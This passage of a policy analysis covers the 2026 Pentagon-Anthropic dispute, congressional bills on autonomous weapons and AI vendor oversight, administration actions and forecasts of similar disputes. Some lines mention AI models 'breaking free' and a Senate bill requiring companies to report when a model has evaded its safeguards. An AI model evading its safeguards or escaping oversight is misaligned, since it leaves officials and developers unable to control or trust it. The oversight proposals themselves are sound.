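Disputes could also recur without becoming public. The Pentagon has not published most of its AI contracts. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the administration and AI companies working on secret safety measures while the companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. A company trying to keep its contracts has good reason to object quietly, or to hold back its objections until a more serious problem arises.

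### What Congress has done

The proposal that most closely addressed the Anthropic case failed within days of the designation. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported on 2 March that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wanted to amend the Defense Production Act to bar agencies from retaliating against AI vendors. His amendment would have prohibited them from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology in situations that could harm US citizens, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16 that Wednesday, the day Hegseth's letters reached Anthropic.

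Liccardo's proposal might well have stopped the designation if it had been law. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, the kind of response Liccardo wanted to ban. But his wording fits Anthropic's surveillance restriction better than its weapons restriction, because an autonomous weapon used overseas might not endanger any Americans. The Pentagon could have argued that it was responding only to the weapons restriction.

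Republicans had their own reason to be uneasy about the designation. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* called it the largest regulation ever imposed on an American AI company and noted that it could undermine the party's principle that regulation helps China. The amendment failed despite this concern.

Attention then moved to the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which Congress treats as must-pass every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons, mostly taken from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's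 testing office would check that weapons work against an adversary who adapts. The draft also bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House draft asked for less. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it gave the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and to say which commanders are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. They warn that the final text might differ substantially from both drafts.

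The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a compromise on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the compromise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for tools that monitor data security in AI systems. It leaves out limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026), so the negotiators were not trying to restrict the Pentagon everywhere they could.

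Even the Senate committee's draft, the stricter of the two on weapons, would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. Its requirement for realistic testing might have eased the weapons dispute, since Anthropic objected partly that nobody had shown Claude to be reliable enough, but the same year's budget request would have cut the testing office by two thirds. On domestic surveillance, where the talks reportedly broke down over bulk data, the draft is less specific than rival bills by the Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. It also regulates weapons rather than suppliers, so it would not have stopped Hegseth from designating Anthropic or Lutnick from sending his letter.

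A newer bill addresses the Pentagon's complaint that AI models are opaque. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed for companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report who can access a model's weights, when a model has evaded its safeguards, and any other worrying behaviour. They would confirm the information at least every 90 days and report serious incidents within 72 hours. With such reports, Michael would have had less room to speculate about backdoors and drift. But a hostile official could search them for grounds to exclude a company, and they would not settle who decides on lawful uses.

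In September, some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption broad enough to let providers agree on common limits could considerably strengthen their position in negotiations, because the Pentagon could replace one company that refused a term but would struggle to replace all of them. For the same reason, anyone who thinks elected officials should set such limits might find an agreement among providers more worrying than Anthropic's refusal.

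### The administration in autumn 2026

By autumn, the administration was treating Anthropic less uniformly than in February. In October the Pentagon said it had finished removing Claude, while GSA expanded its discount deal with the company for civilian agencies. The change was partly compliance with Judge Lin's August ruling, which had blocked the wider ban, but no court required GSA to negotiate a better price.

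Officials were meanwhile keeping more control over AI in general. In July, Chatham House observed that the government was regulating powerful models in a way it had earlier said it would not. In October, the framework for reviewing new models was still secret, and GSA's new clause let agencies suspend a model at any time. Memorandum 11 set deadlines of early September for the weapons directive and early October for the buying procedures.

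This combination makes another government-wide ban over a contract term less likely than it seemed in March, but it does not reduce the likelihood of access orders. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that limit government use, so ending a contract after a refusal could become routine. A provider would then lose its contract without an ultimatum or a presidential post, and the public might never hear of it.

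### Other countries and published forecasts

The closest foreign parallel is Microsoft's decision to disable services for Israel's Unit 8200. The Israeli government is not known to have imposed any penalty beyond moving business to Amazon and Google. Its Nimbus contracts with those two companies already addressed the risk that a provider would refuse service.

Most governments are in a weaker position than Israel or the United States. They all rely on American technology to some degree, and a ministry in a small country cannot threaten a San Francisco company's whole business. A ministry that dislikes a provider's terms can accept them or look elsewhere. An access order from Washington, like the one in June, is a more serious problem for it. Disputes abroad may therefore be mostly about whether governments can get a model at all.

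Published forecasts deal with narrower questions. Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned after the June restrictions that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. If that proves right, officials would have a reason to hold back next time. The historical record is of little help, because one designation of an American company isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the Pentagon's direct agreements with frontier AI companies only began in 2025.

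An access order seems the most likely of the three events to recur in the next year or two. Officials can issue one even if no provider has refused a contract, and each more capable model gives them a new occasion to do so. A public refusal by one of the Pentagon's current suppliers seems much less likely while they compete to supply the same networks. A penalty like the one imposed on Anthropic requires a refusal first, so it should be rarer still, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made it easier to impose.

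### Signs to watch

| Event | Sign of more to come | Sign that 2026 was exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Public refusal | A second provider openly declines a Pentagon term, or objects to a use that appeared after it signed | Providers renew their contracts and publish the limits in full |
| Penalty | An agency uses Section 4713 against another American AI company over its terms | Agencies respond to refusals only by ending the contract, or the full D.C. Circuit narrows the law |
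| Access order | The Commerce Department sends another private letter, or a provider delays a model without explaining why | The department publishes a rule with technical thresholds that companies can check in advance |

The view that the quarrel was personal would be much harder to defend if a new defense secretary made the same demand and a provider other than Anthropic refused it.

Disputes that providers keep quiet are harder to detect, and the best evidence of them will probably come from documents not meant for publication. Contracts released under the Freedom of Information Act could show whether providers asked for limits and then gave them up. Former employees may also describe objections that their companies never made public. Congress could ask about such cases directly when a Pentagon committee on advanced AI delivers its report, due on 31 January 2027. The report must cover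 safeguards for keeping humans in charge of decisions and preventing misuse.
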